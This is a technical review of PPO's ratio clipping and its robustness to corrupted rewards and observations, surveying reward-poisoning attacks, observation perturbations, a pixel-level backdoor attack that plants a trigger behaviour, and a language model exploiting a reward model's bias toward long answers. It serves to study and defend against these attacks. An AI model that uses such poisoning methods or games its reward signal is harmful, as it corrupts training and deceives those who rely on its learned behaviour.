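*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* proposes another way to do without the clip: maximise the unclipped objective and end the epochs early, before the ratios have moved too far. When Garg and colleagues raised the number of epochs from 10 to 20 and then 30 in their unclipped version, the reward fell on all eight tasks, and training became unstable at 30. The average KL divergence was still within its usual range at 30 epochs, so a check on that average alone would not have prevented the drop in reward.

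Clipping removes the gradients of individual samples, while early stopping ends learning on the whole batch. Suppose the learner stops once the average of |ρ − 1| reaches 0.2, and a false reward has pushed the ratio to 5 for 5 per cent of the samples. The average is then already 0.2, so learning stops even if the ratios of the other 95 per cent have barely moved. This prevents the false reward from changing the policy further in that iteration, but it also prevents the learner from learning more from the clean samples.

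Early stopping also cannot prevent damage from the first step. In the earlier two-action example, a false advantage of +1,000 raised ρ to 1.99 in one step. A learner that stopped there would keep that policy unless it also restored the earlier weights. Clipping hardly corrected the policy either.

### Objectives that pull the ratio back

Several alternatives to standard clipping pull the ratio back towards the band on samples where clipping leaves no gradient. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* proposed a rollback, which replaces the flat part of the objective with a downward slope. A coefficient, commonly 0.3, sets its steepness. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (Zhu and Rosendo, 2020) uses a hyperbolic tangent curve instead, so the slope fades as the ratio moves further away. Zhu and Rosendo object to the rollback because its objective can fall without limit when a ratio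 is very large. The pull from the quadratic penalty of Xie and colleagues instead grows with distance.

The table shows the slope of each objective for one sample with A = 1 and ε = 0.2. The rollback and smoothed versions both use a coefficient of 0.3. A positive slope pushes the ratio up and a negative slope pushes it down.

| Objective | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clipping | 1 | 0 | 0 |
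| Rollback | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Smoothed | 1 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Quadratic penalty | 0.5 | −1.5 | −9 |

All four slopes are proportional to the size of the advantage, so a false advantage of +100 pulls its own ratio back a hundred times as strongly as an advantage of +1. In the earlier batch of nine samples with advantage −1 and one with +100, the slope above 1.2 is −0.9 under clipping and −3.9 under the rollback. A policy that overshoots therefore returns to 1.2 more quickly under the rollback, but the ratio should be below 1.

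The gains on clean rewards vary. Zhu and Rosendo compared the first three objectives on five MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each. Their version averaged 8 per cent more reward than PPO and 7 per cent more than the rollback, with the clearest gains on the two tasks with the most inputs and joints. The runs were short, at 250,000 steps on four of the tasks. They also chose their own coefficient separately for each task but kept the rollback's at 0.3 on all but one.

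The quadratic penalty outperformed PPO and six other methods on nearly every summary measure that Xie and colleagues computed over six tasks. With three-layer networks, though, PPO scored higher than the penalty on three of the six tasks, and it fell behind on all six only with seven-layer networks. Controlling the ratios appears to matter most where standard clipping fails to do so.

Tan and colleagues kept the clipped objective but multiplied the weight change from each iteration by a factor, the outer learning rate, before applying it. Standard PPO uses a factor of 1. They tested factors from 0.1 to 4 on 14 tasks, with 64 seeds per task in the final evaluation. Choosing the best factor for each task improved performance by 5 to 10 per cent on simulated robot tasks and a set of planning problems, but not on a set of small Atari-like games.

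With corrupted data, a factor below 1 shrinks everything the policy learned from a batch, and Tan and colleagues describe it as a way to express distrust of a noisy update. A factor above 1 extends the update after clipping, so the clip range doesn't limit the added part. They also tested momentum between iterations, which carries part of each update into later ones. With a momentum factor of 0.5, one corrupted batch would add half its original contribution in the next iteration and a quarter in the one after, even if both of those batches were clean.

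### Clipping-free training of language models

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) extends the quadratic penalty to language models, replacing the clipped objective and leaving the other training settings unchanged. Neither version uses a critic. Instead, the learner generates several answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the others.

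In the first set of experiments, the researchers trained models to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, and varied the number of passes over each batch, up to 16. The clipped baseline was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used adaptation of PPO. The table gives the percentage of 500 competition problems solved by models that had already been trained to follow instructions. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

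| Model size | Before training | Clipped, 4 passes | Penalty, 4 passes | Clipped, 16 passes | Penalty, 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 61.2 | 67.4 | 8.0 | 55.8 |
| 7 | 75.6 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 8.0 | 75.8 |

At 16 passes the clipped models collapsed, while the others kept most of their ability but gained little over their starting points. The penalty did not always prevent collapse. At 16 passes, a 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training fell from 55.3 to 20.6 per cent with the penalty and to 0.2 per cent with clipping.

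The reason for the extra stability is not fully clear. Using a second training program, Çağatan and colleagues found that the KL divergence between successive policies was similar under both objectives. A growing share of the clipped learner's samples fell outside the band, and its policy lost randomness faster. The penalty also weakens the gradient before a ratio reaches the edge (first column of the table of slopes), so a learner trained with it improves more slowly at first.

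The second set of experiments is closer to data corruption because the reward itself was flawed. A separate model scored the answers of an 8-billion-weight language model in place of human judges. Under clipping, the answers grew longer as the reward rose, which Çağatan and colleagues interpret as the learner exploiting the scoring model's preference for long answers. Under the penalty, answer length stayed stable. When another model judged answer quality, the clipped learner won 18.2 per cent of the time and the penalised learner 17.1 per cent. After correcting for length, the win rates were 7.3 and 11.3 per cent. On a test of following precise instructions, the score fell from 59.6 before training to 47.0 under clipping and 55.6 under the penalty.

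A scoring model that scores long answers too highly resembles the faulty sensor that favours the longer aisle, since the same error recurs in every batch. The experiment suggests that a stricter limit on the ratio can reduce how far a learner follows such an error, but it does not establish that the penalty distinguishes the error from the genuine signal. The penalised learner's reward also rose more gradually, so it may have moved less in every direction. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison at equal reward. Çağatan and colleagues did not test tasks with noisier or sparser rewards because, they say, their computing resources were limited.

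## Experiments that corrupt the rewards of a single learner

A scoring model that overrates long answers changes which behaviour earns the most reward, because its error depends on what the learner does. Errors that occur at fixed rates, whatever the learner does, are less dangerous because they weaken the learning signal without reversing it. Researchers have tested PPO with both kinds of error, some accidental and some chosen by an attacker.

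### A judge that makes random mistakes

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used PPO to train agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots by clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging. Desktop programs rarely signal that a task is complete, so a separate vision-language model provided the reward. Given the instruction and the final screenshot, it output 1 if the task seemed complete and 0 otherwise.

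Let m be the share of successes that the judge misses and q the share of failures that it approves. An agent that succeeds with probability p then receives an average reward of

q + (1 − m − q) · p

This rises with p as long as m + q is below 1. If m and q are the same for every way of attempting a task, the agent that succeeds most often still receives the most reward.

A learner needs more data to overcome such noise. On the 840 Linux tasks that the researchers set aside for measuring the judge, its errors imply m ≈ 0.52 and q ≈ 0.25, and it was right only 61 per cent of the time. If two ways of doing a task succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time, this judge would approve about 39 and 37 per cent of the attempts, and a learner would need about 19 times as many attempts to tell the two apart as it would with an error-free judge.

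The researchers also trained agents on a corrected reward:

corrected reward = (judge's reward − q) / (1 − m − q)

The corrected reward averages 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With the Linux error rates, it is 3.30 for an approval and −1.12 for a rejection. The idea comes from work by Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li on perturbed rewards. According to Sumyk and Kosovan, that work represents the corruption as a table of how often each true reward appears as each other value, then uses an estimate of the table to construct a reward that is correct on average.

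The next table gives the percentage of benchmark tasks that the agents completed. Some agents were trained on all three operating systems together and others on one system only.

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Judge's reward, one shared model | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Corrected reward, one shared model | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Judge's reward, separate models | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
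| Corrected reward, separate models | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Training on the uncorrected reward helped on every system, including Linux, where the judge was wrong on two tasks in five. (The paper's conclusion says that uncorrected rewards slightly hurt on the Linux benchmark, which contradicts these figures.)

Correction added 5.1 percentage points on average for the separate models and 1.6 for the shared one, although the formula implies a larger gain for the shared model. For a model trained on one operating system, correction subtracts the same constant from every reward and divides by another, which leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. Advantage normalisation would cancel most of its effect. For a shared model, correction also changes the balance between the systems, because their error rates differ. The larger gain for the separate models may therefore come from the scale of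 the rewards, which affects how fast the critic and the actor learn. It could also be chance, since the paper reports one success rate per setting and no measure of spread.

Correction can backfire if the judge's errors depend on the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent might either do a Linux task properly, succeeding 60 per cent of the time, or leave the screen in a state that merely looks finished. If the judge approves 39 per cent of the proper attempts and, say, 50 per cent of the fake ones, the corrected rewards average 0.6 for the proper method and 1.09 for faking. PPO would then learn to fake, since faking would earn more than even a guaranteed success. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that error rates may vary with the type of task and change as the agent improves, and they suggest estimating the rates separately for each family of tasks.

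### Why uniform corruption mostly fails

An attacker who alters rewards at random steps is much like a judge with fixed error rates. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) uses this kind of attack as its baseline. The attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. It sees only the current state, action and reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The uniform version adds a fixed amount to the reward with a fixed probability at every step.

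The average change to a policy's return is then the average change per step multiplied by the expected episode length. If every policy produces episodes of the same length, every return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The attack also fails if policies with higher returns have longer episodes and the attacker adds reward, because the best policies then gain the most.

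Uniform corruption can work in the warehouse because the longer route collects more of the additions. Adding an average of d per step changes the side aisle's return to 8 + 2d and the main aisle's to 6 + 4d, so the main aisle looks better once d exceeds 1. The attacker could achieve this by adding 2 to more than half of all rewards, or 20 to more than one in twenty, and would have to continue for as long as the robot trained.

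A penalty on the turn into the side aisle only needs to exceed 2. The attacker applies it only when the robot makes that turn, which the robot soon stops doing. Xu and colleagues generalize this into the principle that an efficient attack should make a bad policy the best one under the false rewards, while leaving the rewards for that policy's own actions unchanged. Once the learner has adopted the policy, the attacker needs to alter almost no rewards.

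The same principle explains why reversing the sign of every reward is inefficient. Reversal makes the worst policy the best, but the attacker has to falsify every reward, including those for the behaviour it wants. With 1 per cent of steps corrupted, sign reversal did about as little damage as the uniform attack. On Hopper, the TD3 algorithm scored 3,157 under sign reversal, 3,482 under uniform corruption and 3,502 with no attack.

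Xu and colleagues argue that testing a defence against an attack as weak as reversing the rewards can give a false sense of security, and they criticise the tests of the filtered policy gradient on this ground. The criticism is only partly fair, because those tests also enlarged the reversed rewards enough to make ordinary TRPO fail.

### Penalties tied to actions

Xu and colleagues designed two attacks based on this principle. Both start from an arbitrary policy, usually generated at random, that assigns an action to every state.

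- **Action evasion** subtracts a fixed amount whenever the learner's action is close to the one this policy would choose. The learner comes to avoid those actions. In a maze, the forbidden direction at some crossroads is likely to be the only one that leads to the exit.
- **Action inducing** subtracts the amount whenever the learner's action is not close to the policy's choice. The learner comes to imitate a random policy, which in most environments performs badly. This suits open environments where avoiding one direction does little harm.

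The researchers tested the two attacks and the uniform attack on six learners. Two were Q-learning variants for discrete actions, which trained on four simple control problems. The other four were DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, which trained on simulated robots for 600,000 steps. The attacker could alter the reward on between 0.5 and 20 per cent of the steps. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and recorded the best policy found at any point in training. For the robots, the largest change to a single reward was 3.5 to 6.7 times the range of average reward per step.

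Under the uniform attack, the learners usually performed about as well as they did without an attack. The attacks tied to actions usually did serious damage, with exceptions such as one Q-learning variant on a lunar-landing task. The table shows the best return that two of the learners reached on Hopper, where they scored about 3,500 with true rewards.

| Steps corrupted | TD3, uniform | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing | SAC, uniform | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing |
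|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 |

Action evasion had little effect on SAC with 0.5 per cent of steps corrupted, but destroyed its performance at 2 per cent. Action inducing was less reliable, and did less damage at 2 per cent than at 1 per cent.

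In tests on the discrete problems with no limit on the number of altered steps, small penalties had little effect and larger ones did more harm, but increases beyond a certain size made no difference. Once a penalty is large enough to make an action look worse than its alternatives, making it larger doesn't change which policy is best.

These penalties are large compared with normal rewards, but PPO's reward clipping would probably not affect them. Penalties on Hopper were limited to 25, while a good policy earns about 4 per step. Before clipping, PPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards, which approaches 400 for a good Hopper policy at γ = 0.99. A penalty of 25 would be clipped at a limit of 10 only if that standard deviation were below 2.5.

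### The measured damage to PPO

PPO was one of the learners in those robot experiments, but Xu and colleagues tabulate its results only for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. There they compare action evasion with an earlier attack by Yanchao Sun, Da Huo and Furong Huang (2020). In that attack, the attacker knows the learner's update rule, waits for a complete training batch and then decides which rewards in it to change. The attack therefore works only on learners that update from batches of fresh experience, such as PPO, and it needs more computing power than the learner. In the version used for the comparison, the attacker knows the algorithm but not the weights of the learner's network.

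To be fair to the earlier attack, the experiments used its program and its kind of budget, which limited the root-mean-square change to the rewards in a batch to at most 1. PPO trained for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per episode over all of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack on PPO | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| Sun, Huo and Huang | 25.49 |
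| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, moderately good policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 |

The earlier attack reduced PPO's reward by 15 per cent, and action evasion with a random policy reduced it by 51 per cent. Penalising an expert's actions did the most harm because it steered PPO away from the actions it needed. To do that, an attacker would already need a good policy for the task, which the black-box setting rules out.

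This is direct evidence that PPO's clipping does not stop a persistent attack on its rewards, but it doesn't show how much corruption PPO can tolerate. The attacker had a large budget and could change rewards throughout a batch by eight times the roughly 0.12 per step that a good Swimmer policy earns. The undisturbed learner was also weak, which Xu and colleagues attribute to differences between the earlier program's PPO and the better version in their main experiments. The result covers only one simulated robot, and the designers of the winning attack ran the comparison.

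### What the clip range costs the attacker

Clipping can increase the number of rewards an attacker must alter when the attack penalises a particular action, because the learner takes longer to abandon the action and the attacker alters the reward each time it is chosen. As a rough model, suppose the policy chooses the action half the time and each iteration lowers its probability by 20 per cent, to the edge of the clipping band at ε = 0.2. The attacker alters half the samples in the first batch, 40 per cent in the second, 32 per cent in the third, and so on, for a total of 0.5/ε, or 2.5 batches of altered rewards.

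| ε | Batches of altered rewards | Share of a 600,000-step run with batches of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3.4% |

Halving the clip range doubles the number of steps the attacker must corrupt, but even at ε = 0.05 the total is well within the 20 per cent of steps that Xu and colleagues allowed. The end result is the same in every row. With uniform corruption, the attacker cannot reduce the number of corrupted steps in this way, because the learner never reaches a policy that avoids the altered rewards.

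A real attack could need less or more corruption than the model predicts. Updates on samples of the favoured actions can push the penalised action's ratio outside the clipping band, which shortens the attack. An entropy bonus keeps some probability on the penalised action, so the attacker has to keep adding a little corruption. The model also assumes that the ratios stay in the band, although they often leave it.

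The experiments confirm that the attacker needs to corrupt the rewards less as training proceeds. On the MountainCar task, the learners rarely took the penalised actions after the first few rounds, but those learners were not PPO. TD3, which also has no ratio clipping, maintained its performance on Hopper at 0.5 per cent corruption and collapsed at 1 per cent. Such a threshold in a PPO experiment would therefore not be evidence that clipping caused it.

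### Steering the learner towards a chosen policy

An attacker may want to teach the learner one particular behaviour, such as making a robot always stop at a certain door. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) adapts the same idea to this goal. For discrete actions, the attack subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy. For continuous actions, the penalty is proportional to the distance from the target action, so even a small move closer reduces it.

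On the Acrobot task with a randomly generated target policy, a variant of Q-learning departed from the target on 68 per cent of steps with true rewards and on 2 per cent under the attack. The attack penalised each departure by 5, but it changed rewards by only 0.10 per step on average because departures were so rare. Complex targets were harder to teach. When SAC trained on a walking robot with an expert policy as the target, the average distance between its actions and the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.54 with true rewards to 0.30 under the attack.

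Two alternatives show why the design of the penalty matters. The first rewards the target action as well as punishing the others, so it alters the reward at every step. It used up the same total budget early, and the true rewards that followed contradicted what the learner had learned. The second applies the same penalty to every continuous action outside a neighbourhood of the target. A small neighbourhood is hard to find by trial and error, while a large one allows actions far from the target. This fixed penalty did worse than the proportional penalty at both neighbourhood sizes tested.

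The attack still had some effect after its budget ran out. Xu and Singh explain that once a learner adopts the target policy, it seldom tries anything else, so it gathers true rewards for the alternatives slowly. PPO recovers slowly for the same reason.

PPO appears in only one of the experiments, which again compares the new attack with that of Sun, Huo and Huang on Swimmer. Both attacks tried to make the learner take the same action in every state, the simplest possible goal, and the root-mean-square change to the rewards was limited to 0.5. The two attacks were about equally effective, although the new one had no information about the learner and ran about 50 times faster. On this evidence, knowing PPO's update rule gives an attacker little advantage.

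### PPO against a learner trained to expect poisoning

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer works out its current task from a record of its recent actions and rewards, without changing its weights, so false rewards in that record can mislead it long after its training has ended. To make it robust, the researchers trained it alongside a population of attackers that learned to alter its rewards as harmfully as possible.

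The experiments included PPO for comparison in Miniworld, a simulated 3D room with four coloured boxes. The agent sees small images and earns 1 for each step it spends next to the correct box, in episodes of 250 steps. PPO trained from scratch for 100 episodes in each environment. With clean rewards, it then earned 123.5 per episode (95 per cent confidence interval ± 8.1). The table shows its true reward when the attacker controlled some share of the steps.

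| Steps poisoned | Attacker trained against the robust transformer | Attacker trained against an ordinary transformer | Fixed random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 117.9 ± 8.4 | 115.5 ± 4.1 | 101.5 ± 6.2 |
| 20% | 105.1 ± 8.3 | 109.9 ± 9.0 | 100.6 ± 5.3 |
| 40% | 83.5 ± 7.4 | 83.8 ± 7.2 | 92.9 ± 7.3 |

PPO lost about a third of its reward when trained attackers controlled 40 per cent of the steps, and much less at 10 per cent. None of the attackers had trained against PPO, so the results measure how well attacks trained on other learners transfer to it. An attack trained against PPO might do more damage. At 10 per cent, random alterations did more harm than the trained attackers, which had presumably learned to exploit weaknesses particular to transformers. The attacker draws the random alterations once and keeps them, so they form a persistent bias like the penalties of Xu and colleagues.

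The robust transformer scored between 104.8 and 116.8 with 40 per cent of steps poisoned, close to its clean score of 112.7. At 10 per cent, PPO did about as well as the transformer against the two trained attackers. The comparison is uneven because the transformer had already trained on many related tasks, while PPO learned each one from scratch in 25,000 steps, or 12 iterations with batches of 2,048. If the ratios stay within a clip range of 0.2, 12 iterations are too few for a false signal to raise an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. Longer training could let PPO learn more from the true rewards, but it would also let a consistent bias move the policy further.

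Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the transformer's advantage comes from having learned which tasks are likely. A learner trained on many related tasks can give less weight to an implausible reward, which PPO has no basis for doing. In a small grid world where the largest true reward was 2, one attacker changed it to 3, a value the transformer had never encountered. At first, this led the transformer to stop in a place with a low reward. After another round of training against the attacker, it ignored the change. However, training the transformer requires an expert to supply the correct actions, which is rarely possible for a new task.

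The closest test of PPO without its clip used natural policy gradient, PPO's relative from the theoretical results, in the same grid world. With clean rewards, the method earned 241.7 ± 7.5 per episode. With 40 per cent of steps poisoned, its lowest score against any of the five attackers was 228.1 ± 8.1, about 6 per cent lower. Each alteration could only add 1, subtract 1 or do nothing, and the researchers link the result to the proof that this method tolerates bounded false rewards. They did not run PPO in the grid world or natural policy gradient in Miniworld, so the gap between this 6 per cent loss and PPO's loss of a third in Miniworld may come entirely from the environments.

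### Why these comparisons cannot isolate clipping

None of these four studies varies PPO's clip range while corrupting its rewards. Their comparisons between PPO and other algorithms cannot isolate the effect of clipping, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. TD3, SAC and DDPG store old experience and sample from it repeatedly, so one false reward can affect updates long after the attack. PPO discards its data after each iteration but spreads each error over many actions, while these other methods learn action values step by step.

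Two implementations of PPO may respond differently to false rewards, because reward scaling, advantage normalisation, value clipping and the cap on gradient size all affect the response. The weak Swimmer learner shows how much results depend on the implementation. The studies also measure different things. The main experiments by Xu and colleagues record the best policy found at any point in training, which favours a learner that does well before the attack takes effect, while their Swimmer comparison averages the reward over all of training.

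A direct test would train the same PPO program at several clip ranges and once without ratio clipping, with every other safeguard fixed. Each version would also need runs with true rewards, since a narrow clip range slows correct learning too. The version without clipping might need a smaller learning rate to be stable. With action evasion as the attack, the researchers could count how many rewards the attacker altered before the learner abandoned the penalised actions, then stop the attack and time the recovery. They would also need to record the average of |ρ − 1| to check that the clip range had restrained the ratios. If the rough model above is right, the attacker should have to alter about four times as many rewards at ε = 0.05 as at ε = 0.2, and the learner should end up with the same bad policy either way.

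## Corrupted observations: analysis and experiments

A false observation can distort PPO's learning even when every reward is correct, because it attaches an action and its consequences to the wrong situation. The effect depends on when the corruption happens. A faulty sensor corrupts an observation before the agent acts on it, while an intruder in the training system can alter the stored record after the action. A deployed policy can also receive false observations after it has stopped learning.

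### Observations corrupted before the agent acts

Suppose the warehouse has a second junction where the returns are reversed, with 8 for the main aisle and 6 for the side aisle, and the robot's sensor sometimes reports the wrong junction. The policy chooses its action from the false observation ŝ, and the batch stores ŝ with the action and its probability. During the update, PPO evaluates both the old and the new policy on ŝ, so the ratio starts at 1 and clipping applies to the sample as it would to any other.

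The robot really earned the rewards in such a sample by acting on that reading, so PPO learns which turn earns the most reward on average for each reading. If the robot visits both junctions equally often and the sensor confuses them one time in ten, the visits labelled as the second junction average a reward of 7.8 for the main aisle and 6.2 for the side aisle. The robot learns the right turn for each reading and loses 2 on each misread visit. If the sensor always swaps the junctions, PPO learns the swapped turns and loses nothing until someone repairs the sensor, after which every turn is wrong.

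Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, prove that if the rule for corrupting observations stays fixed, the learner faces an ordinary partially observable problem. Remembering earlier observations can then help, because the robot's route may reveal which junction it has reached. (Huan Zhang led this work. A different group, led by Xuezhou Zhang, proved the earlier theorems about corrupted episodes.)

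The critic also receives the false reading, so it predicts the value of the wrong junction. This distorts the advantages just as a critic error in that state would.

### Records altered after the action

If someone replaces the true observation s with ŝ after the program has stored the action's probability, the ratio at the first gradient step is

ρ = π(a | ŝ) / π(a | s)

which can be far from 1. Clipping can therefore act on the first step, which it cannot do against a false reward. The table applies the earlier gradient cases at ε = 0.2.

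| Probability of the action in s | Probability in ŝ | ρ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Kept, weight 0.1A | Discarded |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.1 | Kept, weight 1.1A | Kept, weight 1.1A |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Discarded | Kept, weight 1.8A |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 18 | Discarded | Kept, weight 18A |

The last row shows the most dangerous case. The agent tried a rare action that went badly, and the attacker replaced the recorded observation with one for which the policy nearly always takes that action. PPO then lowers the action's probability for that observation 18 times as strongly as it would for a genuine sample with the same advantage.

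This kind of tampering is easy to detect in principle. With intact records, every ratio is 1 before the first update step, apart from rounding errors and any random noise in the network, so a program could compute the ratios before updating and reject a batch whose ratios differ from 1 by more than that. The check fails if the attacker also changes the stored probabilities to match, or if the program recomputes them from the altered observations. In both cases the ratio starts at 1, and the update changes the policy at ŝ based on the outcome of an action taken in s.

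### Running statistics of the observations

Many PPO programs normalise each input by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Suppose an input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after 100,000 steps, and then a faulty sensor reports 1,000. The mean barely moves, but the standard deviation rises to 3.3, so the program shrinks the readings that follow to less than a third of their former size. After a million steps the standard deviation is still 1.4. Programs often cut off normalised inputs at 10, which limits the false reading but not its effect on the statistics.

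A change in the normalisation statistics alters the policy without any gradient step. Suppose the robot turns into the side aisle with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−3x)), where x is the normalised input. For a raw reading of 1, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.71 as soon as the statistics change. The ratio is about 0.75, which is outside the clipping band at ε = 0.2. PPO never computes this ratio, because the next batch records probabilities from the altered policy. If the program instead stores raw observations and normalises them again during the update, the ratios start away from 1 and clipping may discard genuine samples.

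### A penalty for reacting to small input changes

Clipping has no effect when false observations arrive only after training. During training, it compares the new and old policies on the same observation, but a deployed policy's safety depends on how much its response changes when the observation changes slightly. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) propose SA-PPO (state-adversarial PPO), which adds a penalty for such changes in response.

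In their model, an attacker replaces the observation of state s with any ŝ from a set of similar states, while the environment continues from the real s. They prove that the worst such attacker can reduce the return by at most

2 (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) × Rₘₐₓ × D

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in s and in ŝ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 19,800 × D. Since the return cannot exceed 100, the bound is informative only if less than about half a per cent of the probability can move. It gives a reason to keep D small, but hardly predicts the loss.

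For a robot whose joint commands come from normal distributions, the penalty for state s is

the maximum over ŝ of ½ Σⱼ ( (μⱼ(ŝ) − μⱼ(s)) / σⱼ )²

where μⱼ is the mean command to joint j and σⱼ its standard deviation. If a small input change can move one joint's mean command from 0.2 to 0.7, and σ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. SA-PPO adds up the penalties for the sampled states and subtracts a multiple of the total from PPO's objective.

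The worst ŝ is hard to find. Ordinary gradient ascent cannot start from s because the gradient of the penalty is zero there. One version of SA-PPO therefore searches with noisy gradient steps, which may miss the worst case. The other uses a convex relaxation, a simplified model of the network that gives an upper bound on the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues tested five attacks on three simulated robots. The attacker could change each normalised input by up to 0.075, or 0.05 for Walker2d. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes with true observations and, after the slash, under whichever attack lowered it most.

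| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO, half the training steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| PPO, all training steps attacked | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| SA-PPO, noisy search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

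Plain PPO lost about 80 per cent of its reward under attack, despite the usual clipping in training. SA-PPO kept much more, though on Hopper it still lost about 60 per cent or more. On Humanoid it also did better than plain PPO without an attack. Across at least 15 training runs per robot, most SA-PPO agents withstood the attacks better than most PPO agents.

SA-PPO computes its penalty around the recorded states. If those states are false, the penalty makes the policy consistent around the wrong states, so SA-PPO protects a deployed policy more than it protects training.

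### Learned attackers

The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues replaces hand-designed attacks with a second neural network that learns to alter observations. PPO trains this attacker, whose reward is the negative of the agent's. The attacker must be able to run the agent but doesn't need access to its weights. It reduced plain PPO's reward on a four-legged robot called Ant to −872, compared with 268 under the strongest earlier attack, by making the robot walk backwards. SA-PPO's reward on the same robot fell to 2,511, compared with 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack.

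The weakness can also arise without neural networks. In a small grid world, the researchers computed the best policy exactly and let the attacker report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The agent then repeatedly walked into a trap. Under the same attack, a policy that remembered earlier observations earned close to the best possible reward.

The researchers also used the learned attacker in training, updating the agent and the attacker in turn. PPO's objective used the false observations the agent had acted on, and substituting the true states made the results worse. The next table has the same format as the last. "Memory" means a recurrent network, which can use past observations. Each result is for the agent with the median robustness out of 21 agents.

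| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Learned attacker | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Learned attacker, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Learned attacker, memory, SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

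Combining all three measures gave the highest reward under attack on every robot. Without an attack, SA-PPO alone halved HalfCheetah's reward, while the combination reduced it much less.

The table also shows how well PPO learns when an attacker corrupts observations before the agent acts. Agents without memory that trained against the learned attacker earned 14 to 30 per cent less than plain PPO when they later received true observations. This moderate loss fits the analysis of the faulty sensor, since the rewards were correct and PPO could adapt to the false readings.

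In the 2020 experiments, attacks during training reduced Hopper's reward to 174, which seems to contradict this. But when the 2021 paper repeated that kind of training with an attack based on the critic, the Hopper agent earned 2,755 with true observations. The collapse may therefore have depended on details of the attack or the code, so it is weak evidence that PPO cannot learn from perturbed observations.

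### Poisoning observations to plant a behaviour

Experiments that secretly corrupt PPO's observations during training are harder to find than those that perturb observations to harden the policy. Xu and colleagues cite early attacks by Behzadan and Munir as examples of perturbing observations during training, but those attacks targeted Q-learning networks. The attack by Sun, Huo and Huang in the Swimmer comparison comes from *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020), whose method allows several kinds of poisoning.

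Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) tested PPO directly in *Execute Order 66*. They changed a small share of the training images in two Atari games, by amounts too small for a person to notice easily, and left the rewards and the policy alone. They wanted the agent to take an action chosen by the attacker in one target situation and play normally otherwise.

The attacker reads the agent's weights and computes two gradients. One is PPO's training gradient on the recorded batch, and the other is the gradient that would make the agent misbehave in the target situation. The attacker then adjusts pixels in the batch to minimise

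1 − the cosine of the angle between the two gradients

When the gradients point in similar directions, PPO's ordinary update also trains the policy to misbehave. The attack works entirely through the direction of the update, so limiting the update's size does not address it. However, PPO discards old batches, so the attacker must keep producing new alterations that suit the current policy.

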